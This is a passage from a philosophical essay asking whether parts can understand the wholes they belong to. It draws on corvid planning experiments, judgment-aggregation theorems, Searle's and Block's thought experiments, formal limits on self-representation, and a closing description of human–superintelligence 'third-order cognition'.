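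Lind sets α at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. For simplicity, this example assumes that learned values start at zero and actions carry no penalty. The first time a raven trades a token, the value of meeting the experimenter rises from 0 to 1.2. The second time, the token's value rises to 0.24, because taking it leads to a meeting worth 1.2. The token's value reaches 1.6 after five trades, 2.1 after six and nearly 6 after 35, the number that the ravens made in training. Lind gives the small piece of food a value of 2, so the token is the better choice after six trades. The model therefore produces the behaviour that Kabadayi and Osvath call self-control, although it includes no ability to imagine the coming 15 minutes.

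The model also explains why the delay mattered. Without a delay, every choice of the object led directly to food, but with a delay, the raven chose the object twice, first from the tray and again when using it, and only the second choice brought food.

The simulated birds hardly ever chose the small piece of food over the token, whereas the real ones did so in about a quarter of trials. But this difference isn't evidence for planning, since a raven that foresaw the better food would have had the same reason to take the token.

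*Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (Hampton, 2019) also concludes that the experiment does not demonstrate planning. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to earlier critics, defined flexible planning as deciding about a future that the animal can't currently perceive, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. Lind's model also meets that definition, so meeting it doesn't show whether ravens imagine anything.

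The same kind of learning could teach a cuttlefish to wait, if waiting is an action that rewards can strengthen. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (2025) reports a related result for memory. Its simulated cuttlefish moved at random until they met prey. Once shrimp, their favourite food, became available only in the third hour of each day, the cuttlefish went to the crabs' location after a one-hour delay and to the shrimps' location after a three-hour delay, much as real cuttlefish do. An animal can therefore learn what it will find, where and when, through quite simple mechanisms.

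### A harder test for crows

If a tool is attractive in itself, an animal should choose it even when it is the wrong tool. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tested this with a team that included both believers and sceptics about animal planning. They taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. Using only the tube, they then taught the crows a routine:

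1. The crow sees an apparatus with food in it for one minute and moves next door.
2. Five minutes later, it chooses one of five objects: the three tools, a ball or a piece of food.
3. Ten minutes after that, it can return to the apparatus with whatever it chose.

In the test, the apparatus was sometimes the platform and sometimes the dispenser. The stick, which had earned the most food in this routine, was now always the wrong choice. Nine crows began training, and four reached the test. They chose correctly in nine, seven, seven and three trials out of ten, compared with the two expected from choosing at random.

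Three of the crows therefore kept track of a particular problem while it was out of sight and resisted a tool that had worked before. Children under five fail a similar test even though they remember which problem they saw. But a crow could also have succeeded without expecting to go back, by remembering the platform and picking the object it had learned to use there. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning. They suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses, because a crow that understood the consequences should then take the food instead of the tool. De Mahy and colleagues criticised the study in 2021, and the researchers replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

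The ravens and crows didn't have to prepare for a need they didn't yet feel, since they wanted food both when they chose and later. Jays provide better evidence of planning for a future need. Kabadayi and Osvath cite experiments in which scrub jays stored the type of food they would lack at the next morning's breakfast, and others in which scrub jays and Eurasian jays stored food for a future hunger that differed from their present one. However, these birds store food in the wild, so they may have evolved a special ability that they can't use for anything else.

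### How far the mechanisms are shared

These experiments support the shared-mechanism reply for inhibition and for holding a goal, because cuttlefish and spiders do both to some degree with brains very unlike ours. The support for planning is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether even apes consider alternatives. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) argue that chimpanzees do, partly because chimpanzees that found a reward in one of two boxes stopped searching, as if they understood that it was in one box or the other but not both. Suddendorf, who also worked on the crow study, and Redshaw hold in *Peeking ahead in space and time* that planning develops late in children and that not all land animals share it.

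None of these animals set itself a new and distant goal. In every case the target was food, and the longest delay in the tool and token experiments was 17 hours, whereas a person may spend twenty years restoring a steam engine. This may be partly because food is the easiest reward to offer and few laboratories could follow one animal's project for a year. Better evidence of such a goal would be an animal that adopted a target no one had trained it to seek, returned to it over weeks and found another way when the first failed.

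In Tomasello's theory, the main difference between people and other apes is in how they act together. Duguid and colleagues (2014) gave pairs a choice between a small reward that each could get alone and a larger one that required both partners. Chimpanzees went for the larger reward and hoped that their partner would follow, whereas four-year-olds communicated first so that they could decide together. If a partner stops doing something they agreed to do together, preschool children will also tell him that he must carry on. Such a child represents a goal that belongs to the pair and can use it to explain what each partner ought to do, so a part can understand the whole it helps to make up, at least when that whole is two people.

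## Committees, companies and states: wholes made of people

Committee members can plan for next year and revise their estimates when new evidence comes in. According to the argument from cells, these are the two abilities that cells lack, so human groups are a better test of what parts can understand. If able, well-informed members couldn't work out why their committee had reached a decision, that would show that a part can have both abilities and still fail to understand its whole.

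Groups can certainly reach decisions that surprise their members. It takes only three people and three questions.

### Three judges whose votes contradict each other

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. A court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. The three judges vote as follows.

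| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a contract case, each judge can be consistent while the majority finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that he is not liable. He is liable if the votes on the first two questions settle the third, but not if only the votes on liability count. Pettit named this problem the *discursive dilemma*, because any group that reasons together can face it. Such a group can't always follow the majority of its members on every question and keep its views consistent.

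The problem need not be rare. If each judge tossed a coin to answer each of the first two questions, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible vote patterns, or about 9 per cent of the time.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. It places three conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

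- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgments that rational members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Each member's judgments must be complete (the member accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts every listed proposition that follows from the ones they accept). The theorem is that no rule satisfying all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.

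A short proof uses the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. Suppose a group has an even number of members, half of whom accept both P and Q and half of whom accept neither. "P and Q" then has as many supporters as its negation, so the group must either accept both, which is inconsistent, or reject both, which leaves its judgments incomplete.

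Suppose a group has an odd number of members. One accepts only P, another accepts only Q, and the rest accept both or neither. Those who accept both outnumber those who accept neither by one. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" then each have a majority of one, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has rejected P. The three judges are the smallest example.

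The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that drops anonymity and lets the rule treat different propositions differently. It requires instead that the group accept whatever its members accept unanimously. If the propositions are connected closely enough, as they are in the court's case, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group's judgments always match one particular member's.

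Groups therefore have to give something up, and what they give up affects whether any member shares the group's whole view. Sometimes the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Majority voting then works for any odd number of members, and the group's judgments are exactly those of the person in the middle. If the group appoints someone to decide for it, its judgments are that person's.

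Another option is to accept only what a very large majority supports. With k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k is enough to keep the group consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose any proposition the group accepts, so the opponents of all the accepted propositions can't add up to the whole group, and at least one member must agree with everything the group accepts. But this rule leaves many questions open. With three propositions, the three judges would need a majority of more than two thirds, which means all three of them, and they would decide nothing because they aren't unanimous on any of the propositions.

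The last option is for the group to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. Unlike the other options, this can give the group a set of views that none of its members holds.

### A decision that nobody voted for

List and Pettit describe an employee-owned company whose workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. The workers all agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

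| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chairperson takes a show of hands on the first three questions and deduces the answer to the fourth, the company gives up the pay rise even though every employee opposes giving it up.

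In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit uses this case against the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that attributing a belief to a group indirectly attributes it to all or most of its members. In this case, no member holds the belief attributed to the group. Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right, though an unusual one. It has no senses or memory apart from its members', it accepts or rejects propositions without degrees of confidence, and it usually has views only on matters that concern its purpose.

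All three employees can still understand the decision, because nine votes and one rule fully explain it. They can also work out what the company would have done in other circumstances. If employee A had thought the danger slight, for example, the first premise would have lost its majority and the company would have kept the pay rise. Working out such alternatives is a demanding test of understanding, and the employees pass it without sharing the company's view. So the fact that a group's mind differs from all of its members' minds doesn't show that they can't understand it.

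Most groups' decisions are harder to keep track of than nine votes because they are made over many years. Pettit argues that earlier decisions constrain later ones, and that a political party would become a laughing-stock if it let each new majority contradict the last. The party must therefore often keep commitments that its current majority would not choose. Anyone who wants to predict what it will do should read its past resolutions as well as poll its members. A new member who hasn't read them may find the party's behaviour baffling, but the minutes contain the missing information.

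When a party keeps a commitment that its members would now rather drop, it does something much like executive function, with the minutes as its working memory. This only weakly supports the shared-mechanism reply, because the party relies heavily on the executive function of the people who remember the minutes and notice contradictions.

### When a joint choice shows intent

In reply to Kulveit, a reader proposed a toy model that gives a more exact test of whether a group acts as one agent. In this model, a choice shows intent if an observer can ascribe beliefs and preferences that make it strictly better than every alternative. The preferences take the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the beliefs can be any beliefs about how the world will respond to the choice.

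To test a group, the observer treats its members' choices as one decision and counts everyone outside the group as part of the world.

The model's two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. They can be playing matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match values it at 1 and a mismatch at 0, and expects the opponent to foresee any fixed choice. Heads and tails are then each worth 0 to that player and a flip is worth 0.5, so choosing to flip shows intent.

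The pair has no opponent who could predict its choice, so flipping a coin only averages over fixed choices and can't beat the best of them. This means that only the four of the nine joint choices that don't involve a coin can show intent by the pair. Two players who both flip are each agents, but they don't form another agent together.

This result depends on what the players believe about each other. If a player thought the opponent would do the same thing whatever the player chose, a flip would again be only an average of heads and tails, and would not show intent in the individual player either.

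The test is also very easy to pass. Two strangers who both happen to choose heads count as having collective intent, because an observer can invent a utility function that values two heads above all else. Two drivers who collide at a crossroads would pass for the same reason. The test is therefore better for ruling out groups as agents than for confirming that they are agents. A group can also pass without its members knowing anything about it, since the two strangers need never have heard of each other.

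### What a coalition can agree on

Ngo's account of coalitional agency also covers how the parts deal with their conflicts. A coalition is *coherent* to the extent that it acts as if it had consistent goals and beliefs. It is *well-founded* to the extent that conflicts between its parts don't cause conflicts within those parts. In a well-founded company, employees can keep doing their jobs while two executives fight for control.

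A country can have either property without the other. Ngo contrasts a country whose east and west are hostile to each other with one whose hostile factions live side by side in every town. Neither country is coherent, but the first could split into two that work, while the second has the same conflict in every neighbourhood. Conversely, a dictatorship can be highly coherent but poorly founded. It can suppress public dissent, but the conflict may continue within families or in people's private thoughts.

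Some readers objected that well-foundedness isn't always desirable. If a virus takes over part of a body, the other parts should fight it, and employees should take sides in a dispute between managers if one of them is embezzling. Another reader proposed a third property, efficiency, because a firm can be coherent, peaceful and full of competent people and still achieve little. So an employee who looks for the hidden purpose behind a strange decision may find none, because the decision came from poor organisation.

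Ngo has remarked that parts which bargain will probably settle on a goal that most of them can understand. This seems plausible, since someone who can't tell what a goal would involve has good reason to hold out for a clearer one. If Ngo is right, wholes formed by bargaining will tend to have goals that most of their parts can understand, however large the wholes become.

But many people never bargained over the aims of the groups they belong to. Most citizens are born into their state, and a new employee usually accepts the firm's aims along with the job. Even people who do bargain often agree only on a procedure, as the employees did when they adopted the show of hands. A goal can also be much easier to understand than the means of achieving it. Shareholders who want a bank to make a profit may have no idea how its financial contracts are supposed to produce one. Ngo's remark is therefore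 a better reason to expect people to understand their groups' goals than every step toward them.

### How far ahead a group plans

If a group's goals lay centuries ahead, its members might not live long enough to recognise them. One commenter suggested that selection limits a group's planning to about the period in which selection could eliminate the group. On this view, companies can make ten-year investments if no competitor could bankrupt them within about ten years. By the same reasoning, cooperation should extend about as far as selection acts on the parts together. Ants in one colony survive or die together, so they mostly cooperate.

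If companies do plan about ten years ahead, many of their employees plan further ahead. A 30-year-old saving to retire at 67 is planning 37 years ahead. The employee's cognitive light cone would then extend further in time than the company's, though the company's may extend further in space. So the staff could not fail to understand such a company because its goals lie too far in the future for them.

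The commenter offered this as one part of a theory and did not think it could explain how millions of people build a country that sets out for the Moon. The proposed explanation was that sufficiently intelligent beings extend their values far beyond the scale on which selection shaped them. In that case, a state's most distant goals come from people who can put them into words. An American president stated the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s in one sentence of a speech, although no single person could have built the rocket.

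### Knowledge that nobody holds in full

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a good everyday reason to think that people can belong to something they don't fully understand. In 1945 he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and no one person has all of it. One person might know about a half-empty ship, and another about an idle machine. In his example, tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a source of supply has closed, and its price rises. People all over the world then use less tin, though hardly any of them know what happened or need to know.

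This obstacle involves both information and capacity. The facts are in too many places for anyone to collect, they change while people are collecting them, and they are too many to think about at once. A planning office would face the same difficulty as a shopkeeper, so even the parts of an economy that specialise in understanding it can't have all the knowledge it uses.

Yet Hayek was part of an economy, and he explained in a few pages why people use less tin when it becomes scarce. He could explain the general pattern without the scattered facts, though he would have needed a great many of them to forecast the price of tin on a given day. It is also doubtful that an economy is an agent. It responds to scarcity, but it is hard to name a goal that would predict its behaviour better than the aims of the buyers and sellers do. If it has no such goal, then people are failing to understand a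 very complicated process rather than an agent's reasons.

### People who work as parts of a mind

Philosophers have also imagined people as parts of something that has a mind, or seems to, more clearly than a company or state does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces one version to a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours receiving binary numbers from their neighbours, doing a small calculation and passing on the results. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them could have guessed this from the calculations, but one sentence of explanation is enough to tell them.

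In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass out, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do and still understands none of the story, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

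According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. He is related to the system as a cell is to a person, except that he is a person himself. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, one understanding only English and the other only Chinese. The philosopher Jack Copeland adds that it is a fallacy to infer that a whole lacks understanding because its parts lack it.

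Neither position gives much support to the idea of a whole that people could never comprehend. If Searle is right, the room understands nothing, so there is no greater mind for him to fail to understand. If the systems reply is right, he is part of something that understands the story while he does not. But he lacks only information, since he can already follow the same kind of story in English and could follow this one if he learned Chinese.

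The memorised version also weakens the one-way claim's assumption that a part would understand its whole by using the whole's mechanisms. Searle would carry out every step of the system's mechanism and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, so using the mechanism is not enough for understanding. It is not necessary either, since a person can predict a friend without using the friend's neurons.

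Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* replaces the single operator with a billion people. Satellites display a letter, and each person in China has a two-way radio and one rule, such as "if the letter is G and a certain input arrives, send a certain signal and change the letter to M." Together they control an artificial body and reproduce the workings of one human mind for an hour. Block doubts that this system would feel anything, such as pain, and uses this to argue against *functionalism*, the theory that having a mental state is a matter of how a system's states relate to one another and to its inputs and outputs. He does not ask what the people would understand.

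A billion people may be far too few to make up the system. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses an objection by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland that it would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people. A hundred million on-off switches can be in about that many states, so a list with a separate rule for every state would need about that many rules. If each person imitated a neuron instead, 85 billion would be enough, about ten times the world's population.

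If the numbers could somehow work, people still couldn't learn what the body was thinking from their own single rule. But anyone who saw the body on television, walking to a bakery with some money, could explain its behaviour as easily as any passer-by. If it moved too slowly to follow, they could watch a speeded-up film, as Block suggests for meeting intelligent beings who live at a different pace. So people can be parts of a system and also observe it from outside, which a liver cell can't do. This works only if the whole does something that its parts can observe. The mind in Block's example is also easy to interpret because it is a human one.

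In another of Block's stories, people much smaller than our elementary particles build fleets of ships and fly them so that each fleet behaves exactly like ordinary matter. You settle among this matter, eat food grown from it and, after a few years, consist mostly of it. Block thinks you would go on thinking and feeling as before.

The crews could plan, weigh evidence and follow instructions as well as we can, yet a crew imitating an electron in your elbow would have no reason to suspect that you exist. The crew would be like a cell with a person's abilities. The story suggests that those abilities are not enough to understand the whole without a way of observing it. The story is less informative about states, because the difference in scale between a citizen and a state is much smaller and citizens can read their state's laws. A human body contains more than 10²⁸ electrons, whereas no state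 has as many as two billion citizens.

### Members who use the institution

People routinely and knowingly use the institutions they belong to. Tumours and selfish genes also use bodies, but without any model of them, so those cases alone would still let someone defend the one-way claim by saying that no part knowingly uses its whole.

If the three judges vote on the premises, the court will find the defendant liable. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, so he considers this verdict wrong. If he also votes that there was no contract, only Judge 3 still supports the first premise, so it fails and the court finds the defendant not liable. To do this deliberately, Judge 1 has to understand the court's procedure and predict how his colleagues will vote.

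Someone who controls the order of business can achieve more without casting a false vote. In Pettit's example, a political party has to take a position on taxes, defence spending and other spending. It has to raise taxes if it raises both kinds of spending, but not if it raises one and cuts the other. The members' views are as follows.

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
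| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Member B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The party can't consistently hold all three majority positions. If it votes on two issues and derives the third from those decisions, the result depends on which issue it leaves for last.

| Issue decided last | Resulting programme | Whose programme it is |
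| --- | --- | --- |
| Other spending | No tax rise, more for defence, less for everything else | A's |
| Defence spending | No tax rise, less for defence, more for everything else | B's |
| Taxes | A tax rise and more spending on both | C's |

Each member is in the minority on exactly one issue, and gets their entire programme adopted if that issue comes last on the agenda. A secretary who sets the agenda can therefore choose the party's policy even if everyone votes honestly.

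Officials have used such powers on a far larger scale. After Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, he used his influence over appointments to place supporters throughout the party, and they helped him defeat his rivals. He could do this because he understood better than most other members how the party worked.

These cases count against the one-way claim even if "use" means "use with understanding". An officer can use an institution even if his power over it is limited, just as people can use their own cells with limited control over them. This would answer a defender who objected that an officer has power only as long as other people carry out his orders, and that the institution can remove him. List and Pettit note, for instance, that a company's directors always face the possibility of a shareholder revolt.

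The impossibility theorem also helps explain why such opportunities are hard to eliminate. A group that needs complete and consistent judgments, whatever its members think, has to give special weight to some members or some questions. Whoever has that weight, or decides which questions get it, can steer the group. Audits and appeals can make steering it riskier, but no voting rule can satisfy all three conditions and keep the group rational.

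## What a part can know about its whole: the formal limits

A national statistical office can count a country's population, but it can't keep a complete record of everything happening there at this moment. The record would have to cover the office's own staff and computers, which change whenever they update it. Several theorems show that difficulties like this exist in principle, so better tools would not remove them. The theorems rule out a complete account of the whole, but understanding it may require much less.

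### Counting states

Suppose a whole is made of 100 units, each either on or off. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. One part consists of 20 of these units, which serve as its memory, so the part has 2²⁰ states, or just over a million. For each of those states, the other 80 units could be in any of 2⁸⁰ states, so each state of the part is compatible with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ states of the whole. The part's memory doesn't determine which of these the whole is in.

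But the part can find out whether most of the other 80 units are on. It can check them one at a time, using seven bits to keep its place and seven to count those that are on. That takes 14 of its 20 bits, and storing the answer afterwards takes only one. If the whole moves left when most of those units are on and right otherwise, that bit predicts the movement perfectly.

Under a different rule, the part could not predict the whole. Suppose a separate coin toss had decided which way the whole moves in each of its 2⁸⁰ states. The shortest statement of this rule would almost certainly be about as long as the full list of results, which the part has no room to store. But an outside observer would have no short description of this whole either, so the whole would fail Kulveit's test, which counts a system as an agent if it has a short and efficient description in terms of goals and beliefs. Any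 whole that passes the test has a summary far shorter than a list of its states. The part might still fail to find that summary, since no general method finds the shortest description of everything, but a huge number of states is not enough to make an agent incomprehensible to its parts.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby applied similar counting to control. Suppose gusts always push a boat to the same side of its course, by a whole number of metres from one to nine. The helmsman knows how far the boat has drifted but can correct only by two, five or eight metres. If he chooses the nearest correction, the boat ends up exactly on course or one metre to either side of it.

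So nine disturbances and three responses leave three outcomes, and no choice of corrections could leave fewer. Making the same correction after two different gusts leaves the boat in two different places. Each final position can therefore result from at most three of the gusts, one for each correction, so nine gusts lead to at least three positions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general rule as

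V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, V(E) the variety of the outcomes, and K the variety that the system absorbs without the regulator. Variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With base-2 logarithms and K = 0, the boat's outcomes have a variety of at least 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585, which is the logarithm of three. If a heavier keel reduced the nine possible drifts to three, K would be 1.585, and three suitable corrections could keep the boat exactly on course.

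The law also limits models, because a model needs enough variety to match the differences it is meant to represent. A part that has to distinguish nine plans of the whole needs at least nine states of its own. But Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the popular stronger claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet this is usually enough to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. Similarly, an employee deciding whether to look for another job only needs to distinguish plans that would keep the job from those that would end it.

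The law also applies to a whole that controls its parts. If a head office can issue only three different orders, it can't respond differently to each of nine problems in its branches, so it has to leave some decisions to the branches.

### An observer inside the system

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) showed that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

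Whatever an observer that is part of a system knows about that system has to be present in the observer's own state, so the observer can't tell apart two states of the system that leave it in the same state. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that at least one such pair always exists. In classical physics this is obvious, because fewer things can vary in the observer than in the whole system.

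More careful measurement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the part with 20 bits copies the state of an outside unit into its memory, and both are now on. The memory would look the same if the copying had failed or if the outside unit had since switched off. The part could check again, but it would have to store the result, and that record could be wrong in the same ways. In practice, observers assume that their instruments work and ignore the states in which they don't. Breuer's theorem doesn't make this assumption unreasonable. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* adds that the state of the whole that the observer can register is incomplete but still real.

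Being inside a system sometimes matters in itself. A clerk told to tick a form's only box if and only if the form has no ticks can't comply, because ticking the box makes the tick wrong and leaving it empty is wrong too. This barrier is one of principle, but it applies only to a record inside the thing it describes. Anyone, including the clerk, can get around it by recording the answer on a second sheet, and a firm's aims are unlikely to depend on such a box.

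### The theorem of Fields, Glazebrook and Levin

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) contains a more ambitious result. It concerns how far any physical system can observe, represent and control its own internal processes, and whether a component that monitors the others would help.

Their model divides a finite world U into a system S and its environment E. In quantum physics, a mathematical object called the Hamiltonian determines how a system changes. The Hamiltonian of U has three terms:

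H(U) = H(S) + H(E) + H(SE)

The first two cover what happens inside S and inside E, and the third covers their interaction. The interaction is weak enough that S and E are not entangled, so each has a definite state of its own. Everything that passes between them must then cross a boundary of N bits, which each side alternately writes and reads. N is much smaller than the number of bits inside either side. It is as if two people in separate rooms could communicate only through a panel of switches in the wall between them.

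Bits on the boundary mean nothing without a standard of comparison, just as a length in metres means nothing without a metre stick. Because the standard has to be a physical thing, physicists call it a *quantum reference frame*. In any case of interest, a frame needs more bits of machinery than it reads from the boundary. For example, a device that reads eight bits and answers yes or no needs an answer for each of 256 patterns. There are 2²⁵⁶ such devices, and the eight bits it reads can't specify which of them it is.

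The theorem has four clauses:

1. A system can't use a frame Q to find out how large Q is, how many bits Q reads or what Q would do with every possible input.
2. It can't use Q to find out these things about any other frame it contains.
3. It can't find out the size or complete behaviour of a frame in any other system.
4. If a system has two components, neither can find out the size or complete behaviour of a frame in the other.

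The first clause holds because Q reads too few bits to count its own machinery. The second holds because Q lacks access to some of the bits that another frame reads. The third holds because the other system's machinery is on the other side of the boundary. The fourth follows from the third, since each component is part of the other's environment.

For classical systems, Fields and colleagues derive the same result from a theorem by Moore, which shows that no finite series of tests can determine what a sealed box does. If a box lights up each time someone presses its button, a thousand presses can't rule out a hidden counter that will keep it dark on the next press.

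It follows that one component can't replace a particular frame in another component with a chosen one. This applies even to an "executive" component that serves as the whole's control centre. It also follows that every model a system has of its surroundings is incomplete, because the system can receive inputs it can't predict.

Adding a component to monitor the system doesn't remove these limits. The monitor has its own boundary, reads only a limited number of bits and can't fully determine its own frames. It also makes the system larger, so a complete account has to include the monitor too. In this model, a system could predict its environment perfectly only if the two came to share their frames. They would then be entangled, so there would no longer be a separate system to make the predictions.

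### Whether the theorem makes wholes incomprehensible

Some examples in Fields and colleagues fit the observation that cells do not understand the person they belong to. Gene networks in a cell receive only coarse signals about the cell's condition, and can't distinguish changes that began inside the cell from those that began outside it. Immune cells recognise certain molecules as foreign and in effect treat everything else as belonging to the body. They therefore represent the body only as whatever is not foreign, which gives them no basis for predicting what it will do.

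People also have faulty models of themselves. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found that people explained their own behaviour using common theories of why people do things, rather than the actual causes. Fields and colleagues discuss this work and conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", meaning that people largely make it up without realising it.

This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a model can be incomplete without being invented. A bus timetable leaves out almost everything about the buses but can still be right about when they leave.

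The third clause also restricts outsiders, and this matters more for the incomprehensibility thesis. A person can't determine the complete behaviour of a friend, a dog or even a sealed box. Yet people often predict and explain what their friends do, so this kind of understanding must require much less than the complete knowledge that the theorem rules out. The theorem therefore isn't enough to make wholes incomprehensible to their parts, because it would then make people incomprehensible to one another as well.

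Fields and colleagues say that a system's environment can judge the reach of the system's goals better than the system can. Outsiders may well see more of what the system does. But the third clause gives them no general advantage, so the claim doesn't seem to follow from the theorem alone.

The paper states that a system can have a model of itself and that a monitoring component can use a model to influence the other components. But by the theorem, the system cannot derive or test such models from its own observations alone. It is left with rules of thumb that it learns with help from its environment. Someone who works in a firm can get that help easily. An employee who expects the firm to buy a rival can read the newspapers, talk to customers and wait to see whether the purchase happens.

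### Programs that contain their own description

A program can obtain its own complete text and use it as it could any other text, for example by printing it or measuring its length. This follows from the *recursion theorem*, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. A full self-description therefore doesn't require an endless series of descriptions, each containing the next.

An instruction in English shows how this works:

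Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself. This doesn't require an endless series of descriptions, because the person writes the words in quotation marks twice, first as plain text and then as a quotation.

This is compatible with the counting argument because a very short program can produce a large number of states. Suppose the 80 units outside the small part form a ring in which exactly one unit is on, and the "on" position moves one place clockwise at every step. A part built to follow this rule has to find that unit only once. After that, it can store the position in seven bits, update it at every step, and always know the state of all 80 units.

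Breuer's theorem still applies to the ring. If a fault switched on a second unit, the part's record would not change, and the part would not detect the fault until it looked. Although the part cannot distinguish all possible states, it can distinguish all those the rule produces, which is enough to predict the ring as long as the rule holds.

A program that has its own full text may still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose a forecasting program is meant to tell, for any program, whether it will answer yes. By the recursion theorem, some program obtains its own text, runs the forecaster on that text and gives the opposite of the forecast answer. The forecaster is wrong about that program, so no forecaster can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, which Fields and colleagues also cite, extends this to every question about what programs do, except questions with the same answer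 for all programs.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not prevent anyone from understanding a particular program, and many are easy to understand. It also assumes unlimited memory. If a machine is finite and its rule is known, one could in principle work through every state. For a machine of 100 units, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion states a second, so the obstacle in that case is capacity.

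A whole can behave like the contrary program if it reads its parts' forecasts. For example, if a firm always does the opposite of what its analyst publicly predicts, she can't publish a correct forecast, but she may still understand the firm perfectly. She could publicly predict that the firm will buy a rival and give a friend a sealed note correctly predicting that it won't. So even a part whose published predictions always fail may be able to explain exactly why they fail.

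### Writing, instruments and other people

The part with 20 bits could also take notes. It could record the state of each of the other 80 units with one mark on paper outside the whole, although some units might change before it finished. Paper inside the whole would help too, but a complete description would then have to include the paper.

People rarely need such a description. A government's statisticians reduce millions of tax returns and business surveys to a few figures, and a minister can use these without reading the returns. Instruments similarly turn things nobody can perceive into readings that anyone can check. Hayek's point about markets still applies, since much of what people know never reaches a survey.

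People can also divide the work of understanding a large firm. Ten specialists might each understand one side of it and explain that side to the others, so that together they could account for a decision that none of them could explain alone. If the team belongs to the firm, then a part of the firm could understand the whole, even if no individual understood all of it.

### People joined to a superintelligence

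*Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* applies the idea of an incomprehensible whole to a possible future in which each person or group is closely connected to an AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Most insects and reptiles perceive, learn and act, which the essay calls first-order cognition. People also monitor their own thoughts, which is second-order cognition. The AI would add a third level, and the person and the AI together would form a single being.

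The essay sets three conditions for third-order cognition. The higher level must identify with the lower one to some degree. The lower level must be unable to form a coherent understanding of the higher one. Signals must pass between them in both directions, whether through typed messages or a direct connection to the brain.

To test the second condition, experimenters check whether the higher level predicts lower-level events better than the best lower-level forecaster does. The margin must be statistically significant and exceed a threshold they set in advance. In the essay, passing this test is sufficient but not necessary. People's failure to interpret the higher level is necessary but not sufficient, because otherwise everything mysterious would count as third-order cognition.

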